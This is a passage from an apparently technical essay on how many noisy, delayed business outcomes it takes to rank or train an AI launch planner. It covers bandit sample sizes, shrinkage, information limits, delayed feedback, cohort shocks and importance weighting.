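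Kaufmann and colleagues give a version with explicit constants. For normally distributed results with a common σ, any method that finds the best plan with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true averages are, needs on average at least

$$2\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_2^2}+\sum_{a=2}^{K}\frac{1}{\Delta_a^2}\right)\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

executions, for δ up to 0.15. Here $\Delta_a$ is the distance between the best plan and plan $a$, and plan 2 is the runner-up. The runner-up's term appears twice because the company also has to execute the best plan often enough to tell it from the runner-up.

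For the eight plans and a 5 percent risk of error, this minimum is about 417 executions, against 1,600 with equal sampling. The gap of 5 between the two best plans accounts for 73 percent of the 417. Dropping bad plans early can therefore save many executions, but most of the remaining ones are needed to choose between two nearly equal plans. If the planner produced more near-ties at the top, each would add a similar number of executions.

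Successive elimination stops when only one plan is left, and nobody knows beforehand when that will be. A company with a fixed budget can use *sequential halving*, also called successive halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced. It divides the budget equally between about log₂ K rounds. In each round it shares that round's executions equally among the surviving plans, then drops the half with the worse averages. With eight plans and 600 executions, it would go like this:

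| Round | Plans | Executions of each | Executions in the round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

A finalist gets 175 executions over the three rounds, compared with 75 under equal sampling. With 175 executions each, the best of the eight plans has a higher average than the second-best about 94 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent with 75 each. The overall chance of picking the best plan is a little lower than 94 percent, because that plan can also be eliminated in an earlier round.

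Sequential halving needs no estimate of the gaps. This is useful because working within a fixed budget appears to be significantly harder when the sum of 1/Δ² isn't known in advance, according to *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016). *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) reports that the method is also close to optimal for the more modest goal of returning a good plan. But its rounds must run one after another, so three rounds of six-month launch plans take a year and a half.

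A company can't safely save executions by checking the results after each one and stopping as soon as the difference passes the threshold meant for a single test, because every check is another chance for a random difference to pass it. In simulations with two options, Kaufmann and colleagues found that stopping this way could push the error rate above the promised level when the gap between the options was small. An older rule with a proven guarantee kept the error rate below that level, but on the harder problem it needed about three times as many trials as less cautious rules. They recommend a threshold that rises very slowly with the number of trials, which avoided most of the extra trials and still kept the error rate below the promised level.

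### Why the winner looks better than it is

The average result of the plan the company picks is too optimistic an estimate of how good that plan is, because the plan with the highest average has usually been lucky as well as good.

For eight plans drawn at random from the planner, with τ = 10 and σ = 30, one can calculate the size of the error:

| Executions per plan | Winner's average observed lead over the planner's mean | Winner's average true lead |
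|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 19.6 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 14.9 | 13.6 |

After each of the eight plans has been executed once, nine-tenths of the winner's apparent advantage is luck. Choosing the winner is still worthwhile, since it earns on average $4,500 more per launch than an average plan. After ten executions of each plan, the gain rises to $10,300 per launch, compared with $14,200 if the company always identified the best plan. The next 720 executions add only $3,300 per launch.

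Testing more plans isn't a substitute for executing each one several times. If the company spread the same 80 executions over 80 plans, one each, the plan with the best measured outcome would on average be only about 7.7 better than the planner's mean, although the plan that was actually best would be about 24 better.

Sequential halving doesn't remove the bias. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that under this method the average of the chosen option tends to be too high and the averages of the rejected ones too low. An unlucky plan drops out early, before further executions can correct its average. The company could get an unbiased average for the winner by executing it again and using only the new results, but it would have to pay for those executions.

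*Shrinkage* corrects the bias without new executions. It pulls each plan's average toward the overall average $\bar s$, and the pull is stronger when the plan's results are less reliable:

$$\text{corrected score}=\bar s+\rho_k\,(\bar s_m-\bar s)$$

Here $\bar s_m$ is plan $m$'s average over $k$ executions and $\rho_k$ is the reliability of that average, from the formula in the previous section. With one execution, $\rho_1$ is 0.10, so a lead of 45.0 shrinks to 4.5, which matches the winner's average true lead in the table. If plan quality and luck are both normally distributed and the company knows τ and σ, the corrected score is right on average, even for the plan that came first.

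When all plans have had the same number of executions and have the same σ, shrinkage changes their scores but not their order. Otherwise it can also change their order. For example, if plan C finished 40 above average in its only execution and plan D averaged 12 above over twenty executions, their corrected leads are 4.0 and 8.3, so D is the better choice.

The same correction lowers the score of the Business Arena winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its average of $188,488 is about $94,200 above the mean of the 15 models. Shrinking it toward that mean, using the ten-run reliability of 0.944 from Pan and colleagues, gives about $183,200. If we use Gemini's own standard deviation, which is unusually large, instead of the common one, the reliability is about 0.85 and the score falls to about $174,400.

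Shrinkage is only as good as the estimate of τ. If the company has tried only a few plans, $\hat\tau^2$ may be zero, and the formula then gives every plan the same score. Equal scores are a reasonable summary of weak evidence, but they don't prove that the plans are equally good.

### Heavy tails

The sample-size formula assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed, which takes many executions when a plan's average depends mostly on rare successes. In the earlier example, plan A yields $1 million in one execution out of 50, and plan B always yields $15,000. Detecting plan A's average advantage of $5,000 takes about 6,150 executions of it, according to the formula. A company that had seen no success in its first 20 executions of plan A would estimate σ as zero and conclude that a single execution was enough.

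The formula requires a finite σ, so it can't be used if the variance is infinite. The guarantees for best-arm identification don't apply directly either. Even-Dar and colleagues assume that outcomes fall within a fixed range, and the proofs by Kaufmann and colleagues for normally distributed outcomes extend only to distributions whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution.

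*Robust means* are averages that a few extreme results can't dominate. One of them, the *median of means*, divides the results into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. A single extreme result can distort only one group's average. If the variance is finite, large errors in the estimate are almost as rare as they would be with normally distributed results, though the number of executions needed grows by a constant factor. This is useful when a method compares many plans and one badly wrong average could eliminate the best of them.

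But robust means can't make up for successes that haven't happened yet. If the company executes plan A 50 times and splits the results into five groups of ten, the median of the group averages is above zero only if at least three groups contain a success. There is a 95 percent chance that fewer than three do, in which case plan A scores zero and ranks below plan B. A trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme results before averaging, would remove the successful launches that make plan A worth choosing. These methods work well against accounting errors and freak events unrelated to the plan. But when a plan's value comes from rare large wins, each group has to be big enough to contain several of them, which takes hundreds of executions per group if one in 50 succeeds.

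## Calculating how many results it takes to train a planner

In the shop example, finding out which of two typical launch plans is better takes 142 executions of each, but training doesn't require ranking them. An update to the planner's weights combines the results of many plans, so it can improve the planner even if the company can't tell which of any two plans is better. The ranking figures may therefore greatly overstate how many executions training needs. This objection is largely correct, and it also changes how the company should use its executions.

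### One execution per plan

Suppose the company can pay for $N$ executions in similar shops. It could execute $N$ different plans once each, or it could execute $N/k$ plans $k$ times each and reward every plan with its average result, which is less noisy. In both cases the update is an average over plans. Each plan's reward varies by $\tau^2$ because plans differ and by $\sigma^2/k$ because of luck, so averaging over $N/k$ plans leaves a squared error roughly proportional to

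$$\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/k}{N/k}=\frac{k\tau^2+\sigma^2}{N}$$

(This treats the size of a plan's gradient as unrelated to its result, and it ignores a correction that is small when updates are noisy.)

The error is smallest at $k=1$. Luck averages out over all $N$ executions, however the company divides them among plans. But the plans are also a random sample of what the planner might have written, and the error from that sampling averages out only over the $N/k$ plans. In the shop example, the numerator is 1,000 with one execution per plan and 1,900 with ten. A company that executes each plan ten times therefore needs 1.9 times as many executions to get an update as precise as it would get by executing each plan once.

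For training, executing the same plan more than once is worthwhile only when plans are expensive to write. If writing a plan costs $c_w$ and each execution costs $c_e$, the best number of executions per plan is about $(\sigma/\tau)\sqrt{c_w/c_e}$, with a minimum of one. If an execution costs $50,000, a second execution of each plan pays off only if writing a plan costs more than about $11,000, and an AI model writes one for far less. The company still needs repeated executions to measure σ, or to choose a single plan for all its shops.

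### Learning from plans that nobody repeats

An artificial example shows how much pooling can achieve. Suppose a launch plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to open with a discount. The choices have equally large effects that add up, and the untrained planner makes each choice at random. For τ to equal 10, the better option in each choice has to earn about 4.5 thousand dollars more than the worse one. Detecting a gap of that size between two fixed plans takes about 700 executions of each.

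But every execution tests all 20 choices at once, because about half of the plans include the discount, whatever else they contain. After 200 executions of 200 different plans, the average update has an 84 percent chance of moving each choice in the right direction, so it gets about 17 of the 20 right. A planner that followed the update on every choice would earn on average about $31,000 more per launch than before. By comparison, picking the winner among eight fixed plans after 800 executions gained $13,600.

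If a plan contains $d$ such choices, the number of executions needed to get 84 percent of them right is about

$$N\approx\frac{d}{\rho_1}$$

where $\rho_1$ is the single-run reliability. Without luck, 20 choices would take about 20 executions. With a reliability of 0.10 they take 200, and if the launches go to randomly chosen shops with no adjustment for the differences between them, they take 520. Noise therefore multiplies the cost of training by 10 or 26 in this example. This is expensive, but it doesn't make training impossible.

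The example assumes favorable conditions for the trainer. Nobody knows how many independent choices a language model makes when it writes a plan. If 1,000 choices shared the same between-plan variance, 200 executions would get only 56 percent of them right, and reaching 84 percent would take 10,000. The correct changes would still outweigh the wrong ones if their effects were additive. But real choices interact (a discount may only help if the shop has ordered enough stock), and the net benefit of changing 1,000 choices at once, about 440 of them for the worse after 200 executions, depends heavily on additivity.

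### How much one result can teach

Information theory puts a limit on what any training method can learn from noisy results. Its unit, the *bit*, is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If luck is normally distributed, one result carries at most

$$\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho_1}$$

bits about how good the plan was. In the shop example this is 0.076 bits. The company has to execute at least 13 plans to learn one bit, at a cost of about $660,000. If differences between shops count as noise too, the limit falls to 0.028 bits, or about 35 executions per bit. A single Business Arena run, with its reliability of 0.626, could carry 0.71 bits, though these would be about which AI model ran the shop.

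Whether 0.076 bits per execution is too little depends on how much the planner has to learn. Picking the best of 1,000 strategies it already knows takes about 10 bits, so it needs at least 131 executions. Learning how retail works from scratch would take far more, but a language model has already read about retail. In the example with 20 choices, 200 executions provide at most 15 bits, and getting 84 percent of the choices right amounts to about 7 bits. A plain policy gradient with an accurate baseline therefore uses roughly half of the available information in that example.

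Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies similar reasoning to current AI training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and it can learn up to 16 bits from each token at first and about 3 bits later on. In reinforcement learning on tasks that end in success or failure, the model may write a long chain of tokens before it receives a single bit. Ord put this chain at more than 10,000 tokens for mathematical reasoning, and guessed about a million for the longest software tasks that AI models could then complete half the time. He concluded that reinforcement learning on those tasks offers something like a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pre-training.

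He also quotes the technology writer Steve Newman on training models to run month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make ..."

Ord's task lengths are now out of date. He used OpenAI's o3, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours, according to the evaluation organization METR. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that its tasks can't reliably measure longer times. If a model's output grows in proportion to the length of the task, getting one bit from a 16-hour task would take about ten million tokens.

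A planner's tokens, though, cost almost nothing compared with a $50,000 launch, because a plan may be a few thousand tokens long. Newman's month limits each project, but not how many projects can run at once. A company that starts 200 launches together gets up to 15 bits when they finish, if no cohort shock distorts the comparison.

In another respect, Ord's limit of one bit per success or failure is too high for plans, because it assumes that the result depends only on what the model wrote. Suppose half of a planner's plans succeed 55 percent of the time and the other half 45 percent of the time. One result carries only 0.007 bits about which kind of plan it was. Ord mentions that a graded reward could carry more than a pass or fail, up to 32 bits for a number stored in 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. In the shop example, the accounts contain at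 most 0.076 bits about the plan, even if they record profit to the dollar, because profit depends mostly on luck and the shop.

Ord cautions that his figures are ceilings, and that a method with a higher ceiling won't necessarily learn more. Some information is also more useful than other information. Whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment matters little. He guesses that reinforcement learning still works so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, though it doesn't generalize widely. If he is right, training on launch plans for shops could produce a model that plans shop launches well, but would be less likely to produce a general strategist.

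Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes Ord's related estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing to match what 100 times more computing achieves when a model is in use. The estimate relies on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and better algorithms can more than double such a slope. These objections suggest that early training methods were far from their limits, so a planner could need fewer executions even if the noise stayed the same. They don't contradict the limit on bits per result.

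### Two kinds of length

In that remark, Newman treats a long project as one long task for the model. For a planner, writing more text adds terms to the gradient, but a longer execution can only change the reward.

The gradient of a text's log-probability is a sum with one term for each token, and the update multiplies every term by the same reward. If the terms were about equally large and unrelated to the reward, the variance of the update would grow in proportion to the text's length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on how to divide credit among a model's actions, gives this rule and adds that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times lower at 100 turns of interaction than at one.

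A later passage of the survey rightly contradicts that. Zhang writes there that the variance depends on how the terms vary together, on the baseline and on the courses of events the model encounters, so no multiplier based on length alone holds universally. For example, tokens the model was almost certain to write contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so ten pages of standard contract language would make a plan much longer without making the update much noisier.

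Longer tasks can still make training harder when the model acts at every step. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with identical decision rules that differed only in how many actions a solution needed. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable, because the agents found successful sequences less often and it was harder to tell which actions had mattered. Training became more stable when the agents could use actions that bundled several steps, or when the goal was broken into subgoals. This worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on the shorter versions could often solve longer ones without further training.

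A written plan is an extreme case of bundling, since a single action by the planner covers six months of work. The study therefore supports training a planner separately from its executor, at least as far as the gradient is concerned. It can't show how a noisy reward affects training, because in Sudoku and Rush Hour the same moves always lead to the same result.

However, shorter isn't always better. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a study of how long agents should be allowed to interact with their environment, reports that a model trained on AppWorld with a limit of 10 interactions earned about 17 percent of the reward, and one with a limit of 30 earned about 60 percent. The gains levelled off after that. An agent that has to stop too early can't finish the task, so its training contains few successes to learn from. A planner limited to half a page might have the same problem, because it couldn't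 include the details that make a plan succeed.

A longer execution delays the result but doesn't necessarily make it less reliable, because it can change both τ and σ. Suppose the company measures the shop's profit after a year instead of six months. If a good plan keeps earning its extra profit at the same rate, τ doubles to 20. If the luck in the two halves of the year is independent, σ rises only to about 42. The reliability then improves from 0.10 to 0.18, and the 20 choices take about 110 executions instead of 200. But if the plan only affects the first six months, τ stays at 10 while σ still rises, and the 20 choices take 380 executions. If early luck compounds so that σ doubles along with τ, they still take 200.

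### What theory proves about rewards that arrive only at the end

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much a learner loses when it sees only the total reward at the end, instead of a reward after every step. They analyse tasks with $H$ steps and total rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm learns a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible after a number of episodes of order

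$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures how complicated the possible reward and value functions are. The *coverability* $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how widely the situations and actions differ between the policies that the learner might choose. This is only about a factor of $H$ worse than a comparable guarantee for rewards after every step, so under these assumptions the learner loses little by waiting for the final result.

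Other assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. Chen and colleagues also construct two-step tasks in which the learner knows in advance how each action changes the situation and $d$ numbers describe the reward. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough if the learner sees a reward after each step, but if it sees only the total, any method needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$.

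That gap can't arise for a planner that acts once. With $H=1$, the reward after the only step is the final result, so both kinds of feedback are the same. The gap could appear if the planner revised its plan after three months, because it would then act twice. Separate results for each half of the project might then be far more useful than the total.

A planner that takes only one action can also need exponentially many executions. The proof shows that the two-step tasks are as hard as a known one-step problem, in which an action earns nothing unless it comes close enough to a hidden target. An extreme example would be a launch plan that makes money only if all 20 of its choices are right. A random plan would succeed about once in a million executions, whereas 200 executions taught the planner most of the choices when their effects added up. Training on outcomes therefore requires partly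 good plans to do somewhat better than bad ones.

The positive guarantee doesn't help much in setting a budget either. For one brief and one action, coverability is the number of different plans that the policies being considered might choose. That number is eight for a choice among eight plans, but enormous for free text unless someone restricts the policies. The algorithm also differs from a policy gradient because it repeatedly tries the policy that looks best under the most optimistic estimates that still fit the data. The $\varepsilon^2$, however, applies much more widely, as it did in ranking.

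### Nineteen thousand executed ideas

The closest real test of this kind of training is the experiment by Si and colleagues on improving AI training code. They executed about 19,000 proposals across two tasks, each once. In each round, the planner wrote a large group of proposals for the same brief, and the researchers updated the planner by comparing each result with the group's average. This removed the situation variance, because every proposal started from the same code.

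On the first task, the rise in average reward from 0.253 to 0.343 is unlikely to be luck. If proposals scored either zero or about 0.45, the average of one round's 256 proposals would have a standard error of 0.014. The task used about ten thousand executions, and the same number of six-month launches would cost about half a billion dollars.

The second task was to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, as well as possible in 25 minutes. Each execution used eight graphics processors, so running a full round of 128 proposals in parallel required 1,024 processors. The reward was one divided by the model's *validation loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Failed executions again scored zero. Over 68 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best proposal in each round did not improve, as on the first task.

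Si and colleagues describe this as a fall in the average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but those numbers are one divided by the average rewards, which include zeros for failed executions. The unmodified code had a loss of 3.255, which is a reward of 0.307. If every working proposal had only matched that reward, a fall in the failure rate from 37 to 20 percent would account for the entire rise in the average reward.

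Under this scoring, a planner could raise its average reward far more by avoiding failures than by having better ideas. The best idea that Si and colleagues found on this task, in a separate search, lowered the loss to 3.141, which corresponds to 0.011 more reward than the unmodified code. A failure lowered the reward by 0.307, about 27 times as much. This planner converged on two simple changes. One replaced a component that rescales numbers inside the network, and the other averaged the network's weights over the course of training.

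Si and colleagues say that executor failures add noise to the reward, since the executor couldn't implement many promising ideas. Only part of this is noise in the sense of σ. If an idea fails every time because it needs software that the executor can't install, the zero is a reliable result for that idea with that executor. The planner correctly learns to avoid such ideas, and changing what it learns would take a more capable executor rather than repeated executions or a larger group.

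A different problem arises if the executor is also learning, because the planner and executor each have to adapt as the other changes. *HiMAC* (2026), which trains the two together, identifies this problem and addresses it by holding the executor fixed while the planner learns. The planner's reward then doesn't vary with the executor's sampling, but it still favours plans that this particular executor can carry out.

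The lack of improvement in the best ideas matters more for research than for shops. A policy gradient raises the average reward, which suits a company that launches whatever the planner writes. A laboratory looking for a breakthrough would accept many failures to get one exceptional idea.

Either kind of training could slow down, though, if the planner's plans become more alike. If τ in the shop example falls from 10 to 5, the reliability drops from 0.10 to 0.027, and each result carries about a quarter as much information. The planner then learns less from later rounds than from the first ones, at the same price.

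Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the first task. They showed the planner ideas from the previous round, rewarded longer outputs, and penalized proposals that resembled earlier ones. The length reward stopped the planner's reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise. The penalty preserved variety, and the performance reward rose about as much as it had without the penalty. They stopped all three attempts after seeing no clear gains in the early rounds, so the results don't rule out a benefit from longer training.

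Results can also improve plans without changing the planner's weights. In the separate search, Si and colleagues put earlier ideas and their results into the model's instructions and asked for improved variants and entirely new ideas. With 500 executions on the first task, the search found a change that raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 percent. With 800 executions on the second, it found one that cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The search used stronger models than the training did, so the comparison doesn't show that searching is better than training. The search also selected ideas for further work if their single result beat the unmodified code. That is reasonable when good ideas stand out clearly, but in the shop example, the best of eight such results would owe nine-tenths of its apparent lead to luck.

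## Accounting for the months between plan and result

In the example with 20 choices, the company can run all 200 launches at once, but it still has to wait six months for the results before it can train the planner on them. During those months, outside events affect the shops, and managers change the plans or give up on them. If training continues on earlier results in the meantime, the planner will have changed by the time the rewards for these plans arrive.

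### Two updates a year

When results take six months, a company that bases each round of plans on the previous round's results can complete only two rounds a year. Launching more plans in parallel makes each round more precise but doesn't add rounds. Si and colleagues trained for 40 rounds on one task and 68 on the other, which would take 20 and 34 years at two rounds a year.

The company could run fewer, larger rounds, but these work less well when choices interact than when their effects add up. A policy gradient estimates the effect of small changes to the current planner, so it contains almost no information about plans that the planner hardly ever writes. To get the planner to write such plans, the company usually has to update it partway toward them and then collect new results from the updated planner's plans.

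Choosing among fixed plans also takes time. Sequential halving cuts 16 plans to 8, 4, 2 and then 1, which takes four six-month rounds, or two years. Keeping only the best quarter each round would take one year, but with the same total budget, each finalist would get a third fewer executions. Successive elimination would be impractical in its original form because it checks the averages after executing each remaining plan once, so a hundred checks would take 50 years.

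A company can also start new launches every month instead of twice a year. After the first six months it gets results every month, which spreads the work more evenly. But the planner still has to make each new plan without results from the last six months of launches, so it takes only two steps a year that each build on the results of the one before.

### Why theory makes delay look cheap

Bandit theory measures *regret*, the total amount by which a learner's results fall short of what the best plan would have earned if the learner had chosen it every time. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, prove that delay adds only a limited amount of regret when each plan's results always come from the same distribution:

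$$\mathbb{E}[R_n]\le\mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}]+\sum_i\Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i^*]$$

Here $R_n$ is the regret after $n$ launches and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between plan $i$ and the best plan. $G_i^*$ is the largest number of plan $i$'s results that the company is waiting for at any one time.

The proof uses an ordinary bandit algorithm and a queue of unused results for each plan. When the algorithm selects a plan, it takes a result from that plan's queue. If the queue is empty, the company keeps launching the plan until a result arrives. The algorithm therefore runs as it would without delay, and the only waste is the extra launches during the wait.

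Suppose the company starts one launch a week and chooses among the eight plans from the ranking example. It makes 26 launches before the first result arrives. If it spreads them evenly over the plans, each launch earns on average $14,000 less than it would have under the best plan, for a total loss of $364,000. The theorem's upper bound is $2.9 million, because it covers the case in which each plan at some point accounts for all 26 outstanding launches. The loss occurs only once, so over ten years of weekly launches it averages $700 per launch.

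The queues work only if an old result is as informative as a new one. Joulani and colleagues also study *adversarial* problems, in which results may change from week to week in any way. For these, they run 27 copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives its last result before its next turn. Each copy therefore learns from only one launch in 27. If the algorithm's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of launches, as is typical, this multiplies the bound by √27, or about 5.2.

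Later algorithms reduce that penalty. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the best possible regret in adversarial problems is of order $\sqrt{KT}+\sqrt{D}$, where $K$ is the number of plans, $T$ the number of launches and $D$ the sum of all the delays. With a constant delay of $d$ launches, $D$ is $dT$, so the delay term $\sqrt{D}$ keeps growing with the number of launches. For eight plans and a delay of 26 launches, it is 1.8 times the first term.

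Markets lie somewhere between these two cases. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, point out that if the environment changes abruptly as often as feedback arrives, every result is obsolete on arrival and learning is impossible. A shop whose customers want something different each season comes close to this if its results take a season to measure. (Vernade and colleagues use early signals to get around the problem, which is a subject for a later section.)

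More executions can't solve this. Baghi (2026), in *Pooling and Drift in Delayed Bandits*, proves that delay causes a minimum amount of regret even for a learner who knows every option's exact average result from $d$ rounds ago. Apart from a factor that depends on how many options drift separately, this minimum is of order $\sqrt{d\,\mathcal{E}}$. Here $\mathcal{E}$ is an upper limit on the total drift, which Baghi measures by taking the largest change in any option's average over the last $d$ rounds, squaring it, and adding up these squares over all rounds. If the averages move twice as far during each wait, the minimum regret doubles. A company that executed every plan a thousand times would know last spring's averages almost perfectly but would still incur this regret in autumn. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and a predictable change such as the Christmas season causes less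 regret.

### Shocks that hit every launch at once

If a shop's luck consists of independent monthly shocks, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of months, so a monthly standard deviation of 12.2 becomes 30 after six months. This assumes that each shock affects only one month's profit. If a shock permanently changes the monthly profit, as when a large customer leaves for good, it affects every later month too. Doubling the period from six months to twelve then multiplies the standard deviation by 2.7 instead of 1.4.

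A cohort shock distorts comparisons between plans that start at different times. Suppose the state of the economy shifts the results of all launches in a half-year by an amount with a standard deviation of 8. If the company tries plan A in spring and plan B in autumn, the timing alone makes their averages differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or 11.3. That is more than the typical gap between two plans. Even with unlimited launches in both seasons, a plan that is truly better by 10 would appear worse 19 percent of the time. To detect that gap with 80 percent power, the company would need more than ten half-years of each plan, which takes over ten years if it alternates between them.

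The remedy is *concurrent random assignment*, in which the company starts both plans in the same half-year and assigns them to shops at random. The recession then lowers both averages equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them, and random assignment prevents the company from giving its favourite plan to the best shops. With 142 launches of each plan in similar shops, the company again has 80 percent power after six months.

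A trainer who launches a round of different plans at once gets most of this benefit automatically. The cohort shock adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't affect the average update. In the shop example, the shock raises the variance of the update by only about 6 percent, and subtracting the round's average result would remove nearly all of that increase.

However, concurrent launches don't help if the event changes which plan is better. Say an opening discount earns an extra $10,000 per shop in a recession and loses $6,000 in normal times, and one half-year in four is a recession. The discount then loses $2,000 on average. If the training round falls in a recession, 200 launches will measure the discount's gain quite precisely, and the planner will learn to offer discounts. If the brief describes the economy, the planner can in principle learn to offer them only in recessions,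 but its training data still include only one recession. For this kind of question, the sample size is closer to the number of half-years than to the number of launches.

Comparisons also go wrong when the shops compete with each other. Suppose two shops share a town and only one offers the discount. It gains $8,000 by taking customers from the other, which loses $8,000. The measured advantage of the discount is $16,000, but the gain would disappear if the company introduced it in both shops, because neither would take customers from the other. Outcome reward would then train the planner to write plans that hurt the company's other shops.

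To avoid this, the company can give all shops in one town the same plan and compare towns. With ten shops per town, 200 launches test only 20 plans, and the trainer needs 1.9 times as many launches for an equally precise update, according to the formula for repeated executions. Shocks that affect a whole town would raise the number of launches needed further. Towns also have to be far enough apart that customers don't travel between them, which rules out most plans for online shops.

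### When the executed plan is not the one the planner wrote

During the six months between plan and result, a new law may ban the discount, head office may adopt a new strategy, or a new manager may keep half the plan and replace the rest. The final profit then results from a mixture of the original plan and later changes, but the trainer still uses it to reward the original plan.

The harm from changing a plan partway through depends on why it changed. A law that applies to every shop is a cohort shock, and a new manager who would have arrived under any plan is ordinary noise. Both make the results less informative without favouring particular plans, except where the change itself affects some plans more than others. Managers also revise plans because they are going badly, which favours the weaker ones. If managers repair weak plans and dilute strong ones enough to halve each plan's difference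 from the average, τ falls from 10 to 5, and the trainer needs about 3.7 times as many executions to learn equally well.

Leaving revised plans out of training would skew the data, because the plans that managers leave alone are mostly the ones that started well, partly through luck. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients stop taking a drug because it isn't helping. In an *intention-to-treat* analysis, they compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, whatever happened later. Similarly, a planner can be rewarded for every plan according to the result that followed from handing it over, including the effects of any revisions. This is the right reward if the same managers will keep revising plans after training, but it is less useful if the company wants a planner whose plans work as written.

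Abandoned launches are a more serious version of this problem because they have no six-month results. Suppose the company stops every launch that is below average after three months, and the trainer discards those launches. Compare a plan that is truly 10 better than average with one that is 10 worse, with luck and the plans' effects spread evenly over the six months. About 59 percent of the good plan's launches pass the three-month check, compared with 41 percent of the weak plan's. The weak plan's launches needed more luck to pass, so their results are more inflated. Among completed launches, the true gap of 20 therefore appears to be only about 14.

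The trainer could instead score an abandoned launch by the money the company made or lost on it, including the cost of closing. Every launch then gets a score, and the reward matches what the company earned. But under this rule, a plan that spends three months building a customer base looks like a failure at the check and is abandoned before it can earn its money back. Training would push the planner toward plans that look good early.

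Continuing a few of the failing launches would correct this. If the company continues a random one in five of them to month six, the trainer can count each of those results five times to stand for the ones that stopped. The update is then correct on average for plans carried out to the end. This is expensive because the company has to keep running launches it expects to lose money on, and noisy because a few results carry so much weight.

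Even when no results are missing, how late a result arrives can depend on how good it is. A launch that goes bankrupt in month two has its final result then, while a success takes the full six months to measure. A trainer who uses every result as soon as it arrives therefore sees the failures first. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) studies problems in which the options share features, much as launch plans share choices. If the delay doesn't depend on the result, it does no more harm than it would with separate options, but if it does, the shared structure fundamentally limits what a learner can do with partial feedback.

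*DORA* (2026), which describes a system for training language models while they are still generating text, contains a real example. Answers from the previous version of the model were correct 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent for the current version. But the older answers were 47 percent longer, because long answers take longer to finish and hard problems need long answers. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the problems were equally difficult. For launches, the simplest precaution is to use none from a given month until all of them, including the ones that failed early, have reached month six.

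### Results from a planner that no longer exists

A company that launches a plan and updates the planner every month trains on *stale outcomes*, because by the time each result arrives, the planner that wrote the plan is six updates old. The same happens if the trainer reuses last year's results to save money. The policy gradient is correct only for plans drawn from the current planner, and an earlier version wrote these.

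*Importance weighting* corrects for this. The trainer multiplies each plan's contribution to the update by

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is how much more likely the current planner is to write plan $y$ than the old planner was. If the current planner is three times as likely to write it, the result counts three times. On average the weighted update is the same as with new plans, as long as the old planner had some chance of writing every plan the new one might write. The trainer has to save either the old planner or the probabilities it gave to its plans.

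The weights can differ enormously, and then a few results determine the whole update. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Ten results with equal weights count as ten, but if one has weight 10 and the other nine have weight 1, they count as 3.3.

For a large batch, the effective share is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. If the logarithm of $w$ is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the average weight is $e^{m+s^2/2}$ and the average squared weight is $e^{2m+2s^2}$, so

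$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{N}\approx\frac{e^{2m+s^2}}{e^{2m+2s^2}}=e^{-s^2}$$

For 200 launches, which cost $10 million, this means:

| Variance of log-weights, s² | Effective share | 200 launches count as |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 61% | 121 |
| 1 | 37% | 74 |
| 2 | 14% | 27 |
| 3 | 5% | 10 |

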